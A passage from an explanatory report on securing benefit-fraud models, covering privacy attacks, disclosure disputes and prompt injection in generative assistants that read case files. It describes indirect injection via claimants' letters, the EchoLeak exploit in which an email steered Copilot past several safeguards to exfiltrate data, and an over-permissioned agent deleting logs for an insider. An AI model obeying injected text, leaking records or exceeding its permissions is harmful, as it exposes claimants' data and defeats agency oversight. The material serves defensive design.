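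Some contracts also deny the agency access to the model's logic, usually to protect trade secrets. The Dutch agency responsible for checking passport photos similarly couldn't verify its supplier's algorithm. Without the list of features, an agency can't judge which fields are worth protecting, and without a copy of the model it can't return to an earlier version. The contract should therefore give the agency (or an independent examiner under a duty of confidentiality) the right to inspect the model and its training data. It should also require the vendor to give notice of every update and preserve old versions. A vendor may charge more for these terms, and a small municipality may lack the bargaining power to get them.

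### Controls through the retraining cycle

Provenance records come first, because later checks depend on them. Each training row should show where its fields came from, who decided the label, when, and whether a flag, a tip or a random check led to the investigation. These records can't show that a label is true, but they let developers count new labels by profile and source before training. The 700 clean claims in the example would stand out, because a profile with 100 past cases would account for 14% of the year's flagged claims. If someone discovers poisoning later, the records also help to find and remove other rows from the same source.

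A digital signature is a code that stops matching a file if anyone alters the file after it is signed. The agency should sign the training table, the code and the finished model once it has checked them, and the scoring server should reject any model without a valid signature. The developer who builds the model shouldn't hold the signing key, because otherwise one dishonest person could both make and approve a bad version. Signing protects only against tampering after the review, since a model that was already poisoned would still get a valid signature.

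New models should use a format that can't run code. If the agency needs an old pickle or RDS file, staff can open and convert it on a computer that has no network access and holds no claimants' data.

Labels from random checks are the best clean reference set, because neither the model nor a fraud group decides which claims get checked. A group can still add genuine claims to the pool, but only about one in a hundred will be checked. The agency should store these labels separately and have different investigators repeat a sample of the checks. It also has to decide how many cases to keep out of training, because a case used to train the model can't independently test it. The 1,000 checks yield only about 20 frauds a year. Keeping half of the cases for testing would leave about ten, so the agency would need several years of results to notice anything but a large drop in recall.

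Before release, developers should run the old and new models on the same recent claims and list every claim the two classify differently. Some differences are normal, since retraining is meant to teach the model something new. Developers should first check last year's 1,000 confirmed frauds. If the new model no longer flags 50 of them, spread across many profiles, that may be acceptable in exchange for better results elsewhere. If 40 of the 50 share one profile, someone should read the new training cases labelled "no fraud" that led to the change.

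Reading those files may not reveal the attack, because in the outsider's version the new cases really are honest. The agency could then release the model but send 50 randomly chosen claims of that profile to investigators over the following months. Suppose the profile now consists of the group's 200 fraudulent claims and 100 ordinary claims, 40 of which are also fraudulent. Then 240 of the 300 claims are fraudulent, and the 50 checks should find about 40 frauds. They would find only two or three if the fraud rate were still the 5% that the model had learned.

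If this happens, the agency should be able to return to the previous model within hours. It therefore has to keep the old model file with its signature, settings and software versions, and practise the switch at least once a year. Staff should restore the old model on a patched system, because an old version of R could bring back the RDS flaw. Rollback fails if the poison has been in the table for several years, because every stored model will have been trained on it. The developers then have to remove the suspect rows and retrain the model, while investigators work from random checks and fixed rules.

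## Preventing leaks and deciding what to publish

An agency that keeps old models and training tables so that it can return to them has more copies that could leak. One well-documented leak from a government fraud model happened without an attack. Rotterdam sent Lighthouse Reports histograms in place of its training data. A histogram needs only the height of each bar, but the file's source code also contained the training records. The city later confirmed the mistake, said "this should not have happened" and reported it to its privacy officer.

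The file left out names and fraud labels, but the records could still identify people. A row with someone's age, district, language, number of children and days at their current address may match only one person in the city, and a neighbour or former partner could know most of those facts. Since the file covered only people the city had investigated, anyone who recognised a row would learn that the person had been investigated. They could also guess the result, because about half of these people had a fraud label.

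The journalists secured the file, restricted access to it and decided to delete it after publication, but another recipient could have posted it online. The single file the city released contained 315 fields for each of thousands of real people, and none of the attacks described below has recovered data on that scale.

Preventing this kind of leak takes little work. The agency can publish charts as images or as tables of counts, and merge any group with fewer than, say, ten people into a larger one. Someone outside the team should then open the file as plain text and search it for real values. Spreadsheets need the same check because they can have hidden sheets. Model files need it too, because many functions in R, the language Rotterdam's model runs in, store a copy of the training table inside the finished model unless the developer switches this off.

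### Finding out whether someone was in the data

Membership inference exploits the tendency of models to be more confident about records they have learned from. A strong version, the likelihood-ratio attack, has four steps:

1. The attacker obtains the target's record, for instance by knowing the person well, and a collection of similar records.
2. They train about a hundred models of their own, half with the target's record and half without it.
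3. They note how confident each model is about the target's label. This gives two bell curves, one for each half.
4. They send the record to the agency's model and check which curve its confidence fits better.

The attacker computes log(*p*_in(*s*)/*p*_out(*s*)), where *s* is that confidence and *p*_in(*s*) and *p*_out(*s*) are the heights of the two curves at *s*. A high value suggests that the person was in the data. To avoid false alarms, the attacker names only people whose value exceeds a strict cut-off.

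Even a strict cut-off can produce many false alarms. Suppose the data includes 10,000 of the 100,000 people who might be in it, and an attack correctly identifies 10% of members but also wrongly flags 1% of non-members. It will flag 1,000 members and 900 non-members, so a positive result is right about 53% of the time. At the example agency, a year's 6,000 investigations cover about 6% of claimants (assuming one claim each), so a positive result from the same attack would be right 39% of the time.

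These rates are close to real measurements on a tabular foundation model, which reads the agency's labelled examples along with each new case. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, attacked a model called TabPFN on five public datasets. The last column below applies their average rates to the 100,000 people in the example:

| Attacker sees | Attacker can add examples | Members found at 1% false alarms | Positive results that are right |
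|---|---|---|---|
| Class only | No | 1.4% | 13% |
| Probabilities | No | 9.9% | 52% |
| Class only | Yes | 29.7% | 77% |
| Probabilities | Yes | 75.4% | 89% |

An attacker who can add examples is dangerous, but at a benefits agency this attacker is most likely an employee who can edit the example file and could probably read it directly. The second row is more relevant to a supplier or partner agency that can send records and see probabilities.

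Averages can also hide the risk to the most exposed people. Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, measured the risk for each record in a maternal health dataset. Against recent versions of TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, the attack's accuracy approached 100% for the most exposed record, compared with 50% for guessing.

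Ordinary tree models seem to leak less. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, attacked decision trees, random forests and boosted trees in about 73,600 combinations of dataset and settings. At a low false-alarm rate, only 451 attacks did statistically significantly better than chance, though most of the datasets were small, which makes significance hard to reach. The difference between the records the attack was most and least sure about was almost always significant. So these models do leak, but rarely so much that an attacker could name people with confidence.

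The riskiest models had many deep trees with few cases at the end of each branch. Developers can often avoid those settings with almost no loss of accuracy. On one medical dataset, excluding risky random forests lowered the best available accuracy by 0.005 and the attack's success by 0.13, both on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

An attacker also needs the target's values for most of the model's features. A former partner could fill in some of Rotterdam's 315 fields but would be unlikely to know how many appointment write-ups the city held. Officials and suppliers are therefore the most likely attackers, and a model with few features is easier to attack in this respect. A successful attack could still do serious harm, because a landlord or employer who learns that someone was in the training data may assume that the person committed fraud.

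### Reconstructing the training data

Reconstruction recovers the contents of training records. Each branch of a tree in a random forest ends in a leaf, and common software stores how many training cases of each class reached that leaf. Suppose a forest was trained on three people's records. One tree splits them by age and shows two people under 27, both labelled "fraud", and one older person labelled "no fraud". Another splits them by parenthood and shows one parent, labelled "no fraud", and two people without children, both labelled "fraud". The parent must be the older person and both young people must be childless, so the two trees together reveal all three records, although neither contains a full one.

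With more people and trees, the attacker can use a solver, a program that searches for a table consistent with every count. In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024) recovered all or nearly all of the training data from forests in which every tree was trained on the whole table. They still recovered most of the data when each tree was trained on a random sample of rows.

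This attack needs the model file, so claimants can't carry it out by submitting applications. It also relies on class counts, which boosted trees like Rotterdam's don't store in the same form. But an agency that publishes a random forest for transparency may also expose its training table.

### Copying the model

In model extraction, an attacker sends records to the agency's model, collects the answers and trains their own model on them. If the copy agrees with the original on most claims, a fraud group can use it to test false applications without filing any, even if the two models differ internally. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards more powerful attacks.

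An attacker can make an exact copy of a model built from decision trees if they can submit any record and get back the closest record that would receive a different decision. The method in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) starts in the middle of the range of possible values. If the answer for an income of $1,500 is that $1,400 would change the decision, the model must have a test at $1,400. The attacker splits the range there and repeats the query in each part until no change within a part would alter the decision. The copy then makes the same decision as the original on every possible record, even if the original combines hundreds of trees.

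The number of questions can grow very quickly, because three tests on each of ten features can create about a million regions (4¹⁰). The attack also requires the service to limit its answers to a region the attacker chooses, which real services rarely do, according to *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). An outsider who has to file a claim for every question couldn't carry out this attack on the example agency. An online calculator that tells people how to change their result would be much more exposed.

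### Explanations help claimants and attackers

Claimants might see a score, a reason code or a counterfactual explanation. A score alone gives an honest claimant nothing to correct and mainly helps someone testing how different answers change it. A reason code such as "savings fell sharply before the application" lets an honest claimant explain that they paid for a funeral, but it also shows a fraudster that the timing matters. A counterfactual explanation, such as "a declared rent below $900 would have avoided the flag", is the most useful to both because it identifies the figure that an honest claimant can check or a fraudster can falsify.

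Explanations may help attackers copy a model less than this suggests. Magara and colleagues took an existing attack that uses explanations and tested its parts separately on six datasets and five types of model. Rankings of the most important features gave the attacker no systematic advantage. One explanation method, LIME, also returns the value ranges it uses for each field, and these raised the copy's agreement with the original by up to 41 percentage points. But by default the ranges are quartiles of background data, so attackers with similar data could calculate them themselves.

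The researchers' own attack used no explanations, yet it beat the original attack by 7 points on numerical data, even when the original had the ranges available. An agency that hides such details while showing exact probabilities therefore gains little protection against copying. The result covers two common explanation methods in their default form, but not counterfactual explanations. The attacker also had sample records and knew the type of model.

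Explanations can also reveal private information about the person they describe. Many tools report Shapley values, which divide a score among the fields that contributed to it. In a linear model with independent fields, a field with value *x* contributes *w*(*x* − *m*), where *w* is the field's weight and *m* is its average. If the field is income, someone who knows that *w* is −0.0001 per dollar and *m* is $1,500 can work out from a contribution of 0.05 that the claimant's income is $1,000.

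*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks through explanations, describes a version of the attack that works approximately on more complex models, including boosted trees. The attacker submits their own records to learn how values correspond to explanations, then uses someone else's explanation to estimate that person's values. Protecting the training data doesn't prevent this, because the target needn't be in it. A landlord who asks to see a claimant's letter, for example, could use the explanation in it to estimate the claimant's income.

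Counterfactual explanations can support membership inference too, according to research cited in *DeepLeak* (2026). The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites findings that better explanations tend to leak more, so an agency can't expect to remove the risk just by choosing a better explanation tool.

A sensible compromise is to explain the decision in full but give only a general description of why the model selected the claim. If an investigator stops a payment because of an undeclared bank account, the claimant needs every fact behind that decision to challenge it. The letter can describe the reason for selection in plain words, without giving each factor's numerical contribution. But claimants who suspect that the model discriminates against them can't test that from a general description and have to rely on an auditor who sees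 more.

### What each protection costs

| Control | Works mainly against | Main gap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded scores | Membership inference and probing | Attackers can send more queries | Staff see less detail |
| Query limits | Model extraction and probing | Extra accounts, stolen files | Delays for developers and testers |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference | Model extraction | Accuracy |
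| Supervised access | Leaks of records during audits | Results may be incomplete or wrong | Months of staff time |

Rounding scores is the easiest control to apply. The example agency can keep exact scores inside the software that picks the top 5,000 claims and show staff only "flagged" or "not flagged". The best available evidence comes from the TabPFN attacks, where showing only the predicted class cut the share of members found from 9.9% to 1.4%. Rounding scores to a few bands would presumably give a share between those two figures.

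Query limits suit agencies because honest staff have little reason to score the same claim dozens of times. A daily cap on each account, with an alert for long series of nearly identical records, would slow extraction while rarely hindering honest staff. Developers and auditors would need exemptions, which would make their accounts worth stealing. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around such limits.

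Differential privacy is the only one of the four with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single record can affect what a model reveals. A training method *K* satisfies it with privacy budget ε if, for any two tables *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ by one record and any set *U* of possible results,

P(*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *U*) ≤ e^ε × P(*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *U*).

Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training, and a smaller ε requires more noise. The formula limits membership inference. An attacker who wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most e^ε times that share of members. With ε = 1, the limit is 2.7%, and a positive result in the example above would be right at most 23% of the time. With ε = 5, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees no protection at this error rate, though a real attack may identify far fewer members. The US Census Bureau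 used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, according to Vassilev and colleagues, so an agency that reports using differential privacy should state its ε.

A strong privacy guarantee can make a model too inaccurate to use. In tests by Wahdany and colleagues, TabPFN's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each of the two classes) fell from 76.7% without protection to 71.2% with their method at ε = 10. At ε = 1, a stronger guarantee, it was 55.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Alrawajfeh and colleagues built a foundation model, PrivTab, that turns the sensitive table into a noisy summary and makes all its predictions from that summary. On 33 datasets, it beat two standard private methods at moderate to strong privacy levels, and attacks on it performed much closer to guessing than attacks on TabPFN did. Creating the summary takes about 10 milliseconds, so the method is practical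 to try, but a benefits agency would still have to compare it with its current model.

Differential privacy doesn't always prevent reconstruction of training data. Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, attacked forests trained on 100 records with only yes-or-no fields. On data about criminal defendants, with ten trees and ε = 5, 7% of the reconstructed fields were wrong, compared with 21% for random guesses. At ε = 0.1 the attack did no better than guessing, but such forests often predicted no better than always giving the most common answer. A few very small or very large forests resisted the attack and still made useful predictions. The attacker needed the model file, so access control remains the first defence.

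Differential privacy's guarantee also applies to each record separately, and one person may have several. Someone with four past investigations has four rows in the table, so their effective ε is four times as large unless the developers set the limit per person. Differential privacy does not protect against model extraction, because it protects the data and not the model.

Supervised access lets outsiders examine a system without taking the records away. When Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for material on its Smart Check model, the city immediately released code and documents. Data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests and the city ran them. It returned total correct and incorrect flags for eight demographic groupings, from three datasets, before and after it tried to remove a bias. The totals showed that the model had first wrongly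 flagged non-Dutch applicants more often and that, after the correction, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often in a live pilot.

The work was slow, and the journalists had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city couldn't reproduce its original division of the data into training and test sets, and some results differed from those in its bias report. An independent auditor working on the city's computers could check more. Totals can also leak personal information, since comparing two tables that differ by one person reveals that person's result. Preen and Smith describe how trained staff at secure research centres check every output before release, usually requiring a minimum count in each cell. The pair also propose quick checks for models, which can show that a model is too risky to release but can't show that it is safe.

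### The dispute over secrecy

Agencies that keep a model secret usually argue that people would game it if it were public, and some evidence supports this. Scores in Colombia bunched below the threshold after officials received the formula, and disclosure made predictions worse in the Nairobi experiment. But in both cases people learned the formula itself, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of publishing a list of features without their weights, or the error rates of a model with hundreds of fields.

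Agencies also withhold material for reasons unrelated to gaming, such as protecting a supplier's trade secrets, which may be contractually required. Feathers reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American non-profit group, asked US agencies for validation tests of a fraud model they had bought. The agencies resisted, saying the results were proprietary or confidential.

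Disclosure helps people challenge decisions made about them. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that automatically denied benefits to tens of thousands of qualified people, with an error rate of 93%. Ten years after its launch, the claimants' lawyers still didn't fully understand how it worked, and most of what they knew came from lawsuits. Disclosure also lets outsiders find faults that an agency has missed or ignored. Rotterdam had written a script to test its model for unequal treatment but confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it never used the script.

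In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag possible benefit and tax fraud, breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found the law too opaque and too hard to verify. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly because people might adapt their behaviour. The judges hadn't seen the model, so they couldn't check the state's description of the system. The ruling makes total secrecy hard to defend, though it doesn't require agencies to publish every threshold.

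A British case from 2025, *Elsbury v Information Commissioner*, concerned a narrower kind of secrecy. A tax adviser had asked HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, about its use of AI in checking claims for research tax credits. HMRC first refused to release the information because it might harm tax collection, and later refused even to confirm that it held any. The First-tier Tribunal ordered HMRC to confirm or deny that it held the information, and found that the information regulator had given transparency too little weight. The order didn't require HMRC to reveal how any system worked. The argument that disclosure helps people game a system is weakest in a case like this, because knowing only that a tool exists gives a dishonest applicant almost no help.

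The French family-benefits agency, CNAF, gave the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net the source code for retired versions of its risk model, but withheld the current version because it might help fraudsters. The group used the old code to show that a low income could raise a family's score. Releasing old versions is only a partial compromise, though, because models change slowly. About 70% of the variables in Rotterdam's 2017–2018 model were still in the 2020–2021 version. A retired model can therefore reveal much about its successor, while critics can't be sure that a fault they find in it still exists.

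In Britain, central government departments fill in a standard public form, called an algorithmic transparency record, for each tool, and can leave out details that would cause harm. DWP's record for its advances model leaves out the architecture and the description of the training data. Withholding the architecture may slow down an attacker. A general account of where the labels came from seems harder for a claimant to exploit, and without one nobody outside can judge whether the model learned from a biased sample.

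### What to publish

An agency can divide its material by who needs it and what an attacker could do with it:

| Release | Material |
|---|---|
| In full | The system's existence, purpose, legal basis and supplier; the role of staff; the appeal route; yearly numbers of flags and confirmed frauds; results of random checks; error rates for each large enough group |
| In summary | Features by category and source; origin and period of the training data; how labels were decided; security tests and major changes |
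| To auditors only | Code, model file, exact weights and thresholds; individual records under supervision; access logs |
| Not at all | Training records, other people's scores, passwords and signing keys, open investigations, unrepaired weaknesses |

The summary should name sensitive features such as age, nationality or language individually. Claimants can't change their age, so explaining how the model uses it doesn't let them game the score. A group that chooses among stolen identities could use the information, but identity checks are a better defence against that than secrecy. The agency can describe easily faked fields in broader terms, such as "recent changes in savings".

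"Not at all" applies to the public and outside auditors. Claimants may still have a legal right to their own data, and a court or regulator may order the agency to disclose more. The agency should keep a releasable version of each document with the secrets already removed, so that it doesn't have to search for them under a deadline.

Some agencies will want to publish their code to gain public trust, as Amsterdam did. They should first remove test records and passwords, and check that the code doesn't contain thresholds they meant to withhold. Before publishing a model file, they should test whether an attacker could use it to tell if a person's record was in the training data. If the model is a random forest, they should also test whether the training records can be reconstructed from it.

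### Evidence for a claim of gaming

An agency that refuses disclosure because claimants might game the system should identify exactly which detail would help them do so, which field they would change and how difficult it would likely be to change. It should also check what people already know from application forms, refusal letters and online forums, since withholding information they already have won't prevent gaming.

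An agency can test whether publishing a document about its model would help people evade fraud detection. One group of staff gets only the public application form, and another also gets the document the agency may publish. Each group prepares 200 invented fraudulent claims, which the agency scores on a test copy of the model. Suppose the model flags 50% of the first group's claims. If it flags 47% of the second group's, the difference could easily be chance, and the test gives no evidence for keeping the document secret. If it flags only 20%, publishing the document poses a real risk. The agency should then repeat the test with a shorter document, because a list of features may be harmless even if exact thresholds are not.

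The agency can also use the result to estimate the financial cost of publication. If publication led a tenth of the example agency's 2,000 fraudsters to adjust their claims, and their chance of being flagged fell from 50% to 20%, the agency would miss another 60 frauds, at a cost of $180,000 a year. Whether or not the agency decides that public scrutiny is worth that cost, a court or information regulator can examine the figure and the assumption behind it. The share of fraudsters who would respond is the weakest part of the estimate, so the agency should give a range.

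Someone outside the team that built the model should review the test, because the builders may also want to avoid embarrassment. The refusal should lapse at the next retraining unless the agency repeats the test on the new model and gets a similar result.

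## Securing generative systems that read case files

Keeping a fraud model's details secret does not protect the systems that handle a case after the model flags it. If one of those systems is a generative model that reads correspondence, the person under suspicion can send it text by letter without knowing any of the fraud model's features or thresholds.

### The IRS pilot

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is developing a system of this kind. Its machine-learning models already flag anomalous tax returns, which the agency compares with other data to judge the risk of identity theft or fraud. In November 2026, Jim Clifford, its director of return integrity and compliance services, described a pilot of an AI agent for the next stage. According to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, the agent would read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it,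 "build a case" and hand it to an employee for a decision. Clifford gave no deployment date but said the IRS would extend the tool to other areas if tests succeed. The article doesn't cover which records the agent could open or how the IRS would protect it from instructions in a taxpayer's reply.

The IRS has reason to want help with reading. Its workforce fell from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026). But its risk assessments seem to lag behind its use of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US government's auditors, counted 126 active AI uses at the agency in June 2025. By September 2026 there were hundreds, and the IRS had not assessed the risks of some of them, according to Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026).

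### Why a prompt has no range check

A scoring model computes a score from a fixed list of fields. If an applicant controls only the income field, software can reject anything except a number between, say, 0 and 20,000. The applicant can still enter a false figure in that range, but the agency can run the model on every allowed income in advance to find the lowest score a false income could produce.

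A generative model receives the agency's instructions and then the case documents as a single text, and draws its answer from a probability distribution conditioned on that text. The agency can't apply a range check to the documents, because an honest letter can contain almost any sentence. It also can't test every case in advance, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹²⁰⁰ possible letters of 300 words.

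Security staff often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no such separation, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

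In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the system, for example as a user of a public chatbot. In an indirect one, the attacker puts the instruction in something the system will read later, such as a letter, an email or a web page. David C's example is a job applicant who hides text in a CV to make a recruiter's system approve it. A taxpayer whom the IRS already suspects of fraud would have the same opportunity when replying to the agency.

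### What the security agencies advise

David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He recommends treating a language model as a "confusable deputy", a component that someone with less authority can trick into using its authority for them. Designers should therefore limit what a tricked model can do, using ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. He suggests that an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model. He argues from how the models work and gives no measured success rates, so an agency can't use his argument to estimate how often a given defence fails.

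In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly advised organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). In a notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, but warned that combining autonomy, tools and privileges creates openings for prompt injection and data theft.

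The IRS pilot is hard to reconcile with the May guidance, which calls for both low-risk work and non-sensitive data. A tax fraud file is certainly sensitive, even if the agency could argue that sorting and summarising letters is low-risk clerical work because an employee makes the decision.

### One false income letter

Suppose a claimant at the example agency earns $1,900 a month and sends a forged employer's letter that puts the wage at $900. The letter could reach a scoring model or a generative assistant:

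| Stage | Scoring model | Generative system |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A clerk enters $900 in the income field | The whole letter enters the prompt |
| Result | The score falls | The summary gives the wage as $900 and may leave out a bank record that contradicts it |
| Search | None | The system may look for the wrong employer or open another person's file |
| Action | None | The system may send a message or close the case, if it has the tools |

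The false wage is the same problem in both systems, and comparing the figure with tax records works against it in both. The other effects need different controls, and some don't require an injection. If the letter falsely states that the employer has changed its name, an agent may search for the new name, find nothing and report that no record contradicts the claim. A human clerk could make the same mistake, though one who had handled other claims from that employer might notice.

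An injection could go further and make the system omit the bank deposits from its summary. Normally, the example agency's investigators recognise every flagged fraud, so the fraudster gets nothing. If we assume that the inserted text would mislead the investigator in one case out of five, it would be worth $600 on average to a fraudster, who could copy it from a forum at almost no cost. If 200 of the 1,000 flagged fraudsters used it, 40 would get paid, costing the agency $120,000.

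Even a very low success rate can be enough for an attacker who wants data. If each letter independently has a 2% chance of working, 100 letters have an 87% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A defence that stops 98% of attempts would therefore greatly reduce fraud losses but might not prevent a serious leak.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw

Researchers at the security company Aim Labs demonstrated such a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's emails and files to answer questions. They reported the vulnerability, known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. An outsider sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal files, followed the instructions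 and put confidential details into a link in its answer. The employee's program loaded the link automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

Microsoft already had a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser policy that blocked content from unapproved sites. The researchers found a way around each of these safeguards, showing that the attack worked in a widely used product. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

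EchoLeak fits a pattern that Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. A system is exposed to data theft when it combines private data, text that an attacker can write and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

The planned IRS agent would have the first two by design, because it would read a suspect's reply as part of a tax case. Whether it could also send data out depends on its tools. The work Clifford wanted to hand over included organising correspondence with the taxpayer. If that extends to sending letters, an injected instruction could cause the agency to post another person's data to the attacker. Even a draft that an employee signs could leak data if the employee doesn't notice that some details come from another file.

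### Leaks from document stores and staff prompts

An assistant can show staff records they should not see, even without an attack. From September to December 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 employees access to Copilot. The findings report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, warns that because Copilot searches with the user's own access rights, it may show users files they should never have been able to open. An employee who does not know that a badly protected folder exists can now come across its contents by asking the assistant an innocent question.

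An agency can limit the damage by restricting which files the assistant can search before the model sees any text. If the example agency's assistant uses a shared account that can open every file, one injected letter puts 100,000 claims at risk. If the assistant has only the rights of the investigator using it, the letter exposes about 300 cases. If ordinary software restricts the search to the open case, the letter exposes only that case. This last restriction also prevents the assistant from noticing that five claims use the same forged letter, but a separate program can look for such duplicates without a language model.

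Staff can also leak records by pasting them into a public chatbot, for help with a difficult letter, for example. The data never passes through the agency's own AI systems, so controls on those systems don't help. A US inspector general's report, *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated*, recommended that the IRS use its traffic logs to find out which outside generative AI sites staff visited and restrict access to them. Blocking these sites is a sensible first step, but a caseworker can still photograph a letter with a personal phone and upload it to a chatbot. Offering an approved assistant gives staff less reason to do that.

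David C recommends considering full logs of prompts and answers, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an injection and failed attempts to use a tool can reveal an attack early. These logs create another store of personal data, and a prompt that contains a claimant's file is as sensitive as the file itself. The example agency should therefore give the log the same access limits and deletion dates as the case records.

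### Missing and invented content in summaries

Generative systems also produce false summaries when nobody is attacking them. Between May and December 2024, the UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, piloted a tool that summarises interview transcripts and another that searches information about conditions in claimants' home countries. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports the results.

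Specialists checked every summary before caseworkers used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Of the users who received the rest, 23% said they were not fully confident in them. That figure measures opinion, so it doesn't show how many errors the specialists missed.

If the example agency summarised all 6,000 of its investigations with a tool that had the same 9% error rate, it would produce 540 bad summaries a year. Most would concern honest people, who make up about four fifths of those it investigates. A summary that left out a claimant's explanation for a large deposit could cost them $3,000, and they might never learn that the investigator hadn't seen the explanation. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, criticises the asylum tool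 for this, warning that omissions may affect the outcome of cases in ways that are neither transparent nor predictable.

A high normal error rate also makes attacks harder to detect. With 540 bad summaries expected, the count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 22, so 20 manipulated summaries wouldn't stand out in the total. The agency should record what each bad summary got wrong. If 15 summaries omit the same kind of bank record, the pattern may reveal an attack that isn't visible in the overall error rate.

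The time savings depend on how much checking the agency does. The asylum tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, according to EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*. At 6,000 cases a year, that would be 2,300 hours. If a specialist spent, for example, ten minutes checking each summary, the saving would fall to 1,300 hours, and if a proper check took 23 minutes, there would be no saving.

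A model can invent content even when it has the right documents. The six agencies behind the May 2026 guidance note that a model with access to documents may still draw on what it learned in training, often without showing that it has done so. In a tax case, the model might fill a gap in a taxpayer's letter with a typical explanation that the taxpayer never gave.

The person affected can challenge a false summary only if the agency has kept the evidence. In Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), Kerry Thornhill asks what the agency must keep "so the taxpayer can ask what was left out". At a minimum, this seems to include the original reply, a list of the documents the agent opened, its instructions and model version, and the summary before anyone edited it. The instructions matter because they can change what a summary leaves out. Open Rights Group objects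 that there is no guarantee that the asylum tool's prompts won't be altered from case to case. An agency can answer that objection by controlling changes to prompts as it would changes to a risk threshold.

### Corrupted reference documents

A false page in a policy manual affects every case for which the system retrieves it, whereas a false letter normally affects only one. Suppose someone changes the example agency's income limit from $1,200 to $2,100 in the copy of the manual that the assistant searches. The assistant would then report that a claimant earning $1,900 qualifies, and would correctly cite the altered page. An investigator who followed the link would see the false figure and consider it confirmed.

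This attack needs no inserted instructions, so a filter that looks for them would not detect it. It works like data poisoning, except that the false information takes effect immediately rather than after the next retraining. A careless employee may also cause the problem by uploading a draft or leaving an outdated version in the folder.

The most useful control is to separate reference documents from case documents and let the assistant take rules only from the reference documents. Only a few staff should be able to add reference documents, and a second person should approve each change. The agency can sign each approved version, as it does with model files, and have ordinary software reject any page without a valid signature. It can also ask the assistant 50 questions with known answers every morning, including one about the current income limit. This will catch a changed limit within a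 day but may miss a small change to a rare exception.

Web pages are a greater risk because the agency can't sign them. The May 2026 guidance mentions web search as a route for indirect injection. An assistant that explains benefit rules rarely needs the open internet and can usually work from a stored copy of the official pages.

### Tools with too many permissions

The six agencies describe a hypothetical organisation that lets an agent manage purchases and gives it broad access to the organisation's finances, emails and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent acting within its permissions.

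In another scenario, an insider asks an agent that installs software updates to clean up the firewall logs as well. The insider has no right to delete logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them. Checking only the agent's rights would not prevent this. For each action, the software should also check whether the person who made the request has the right to do it themselves.

David C recommends a related rule, taken from an online discussion between two developers, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the outsider whose text it is processing. A taxpayer can't read other people's returns or close their own fraud case, so an agent reading the taxpayer's reply shouldn't be able to do either. The rule is awkward for an agent that "builds a case", because the agent presumably has to compare the reply with bank or employer records that the taxpayer can't see.

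An agency can avoid this by splitting the work. A model with no tools reads the letter and returns only a few facts, such as the stated wage and the employer's name. Ordinary software then compares those facts with the confidential records. The text that might contain an instruction never reaches a component that can act on it. The May 2026 guidance similarly recommends separating agents that read from agents that act.

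### When a summary becomes a label

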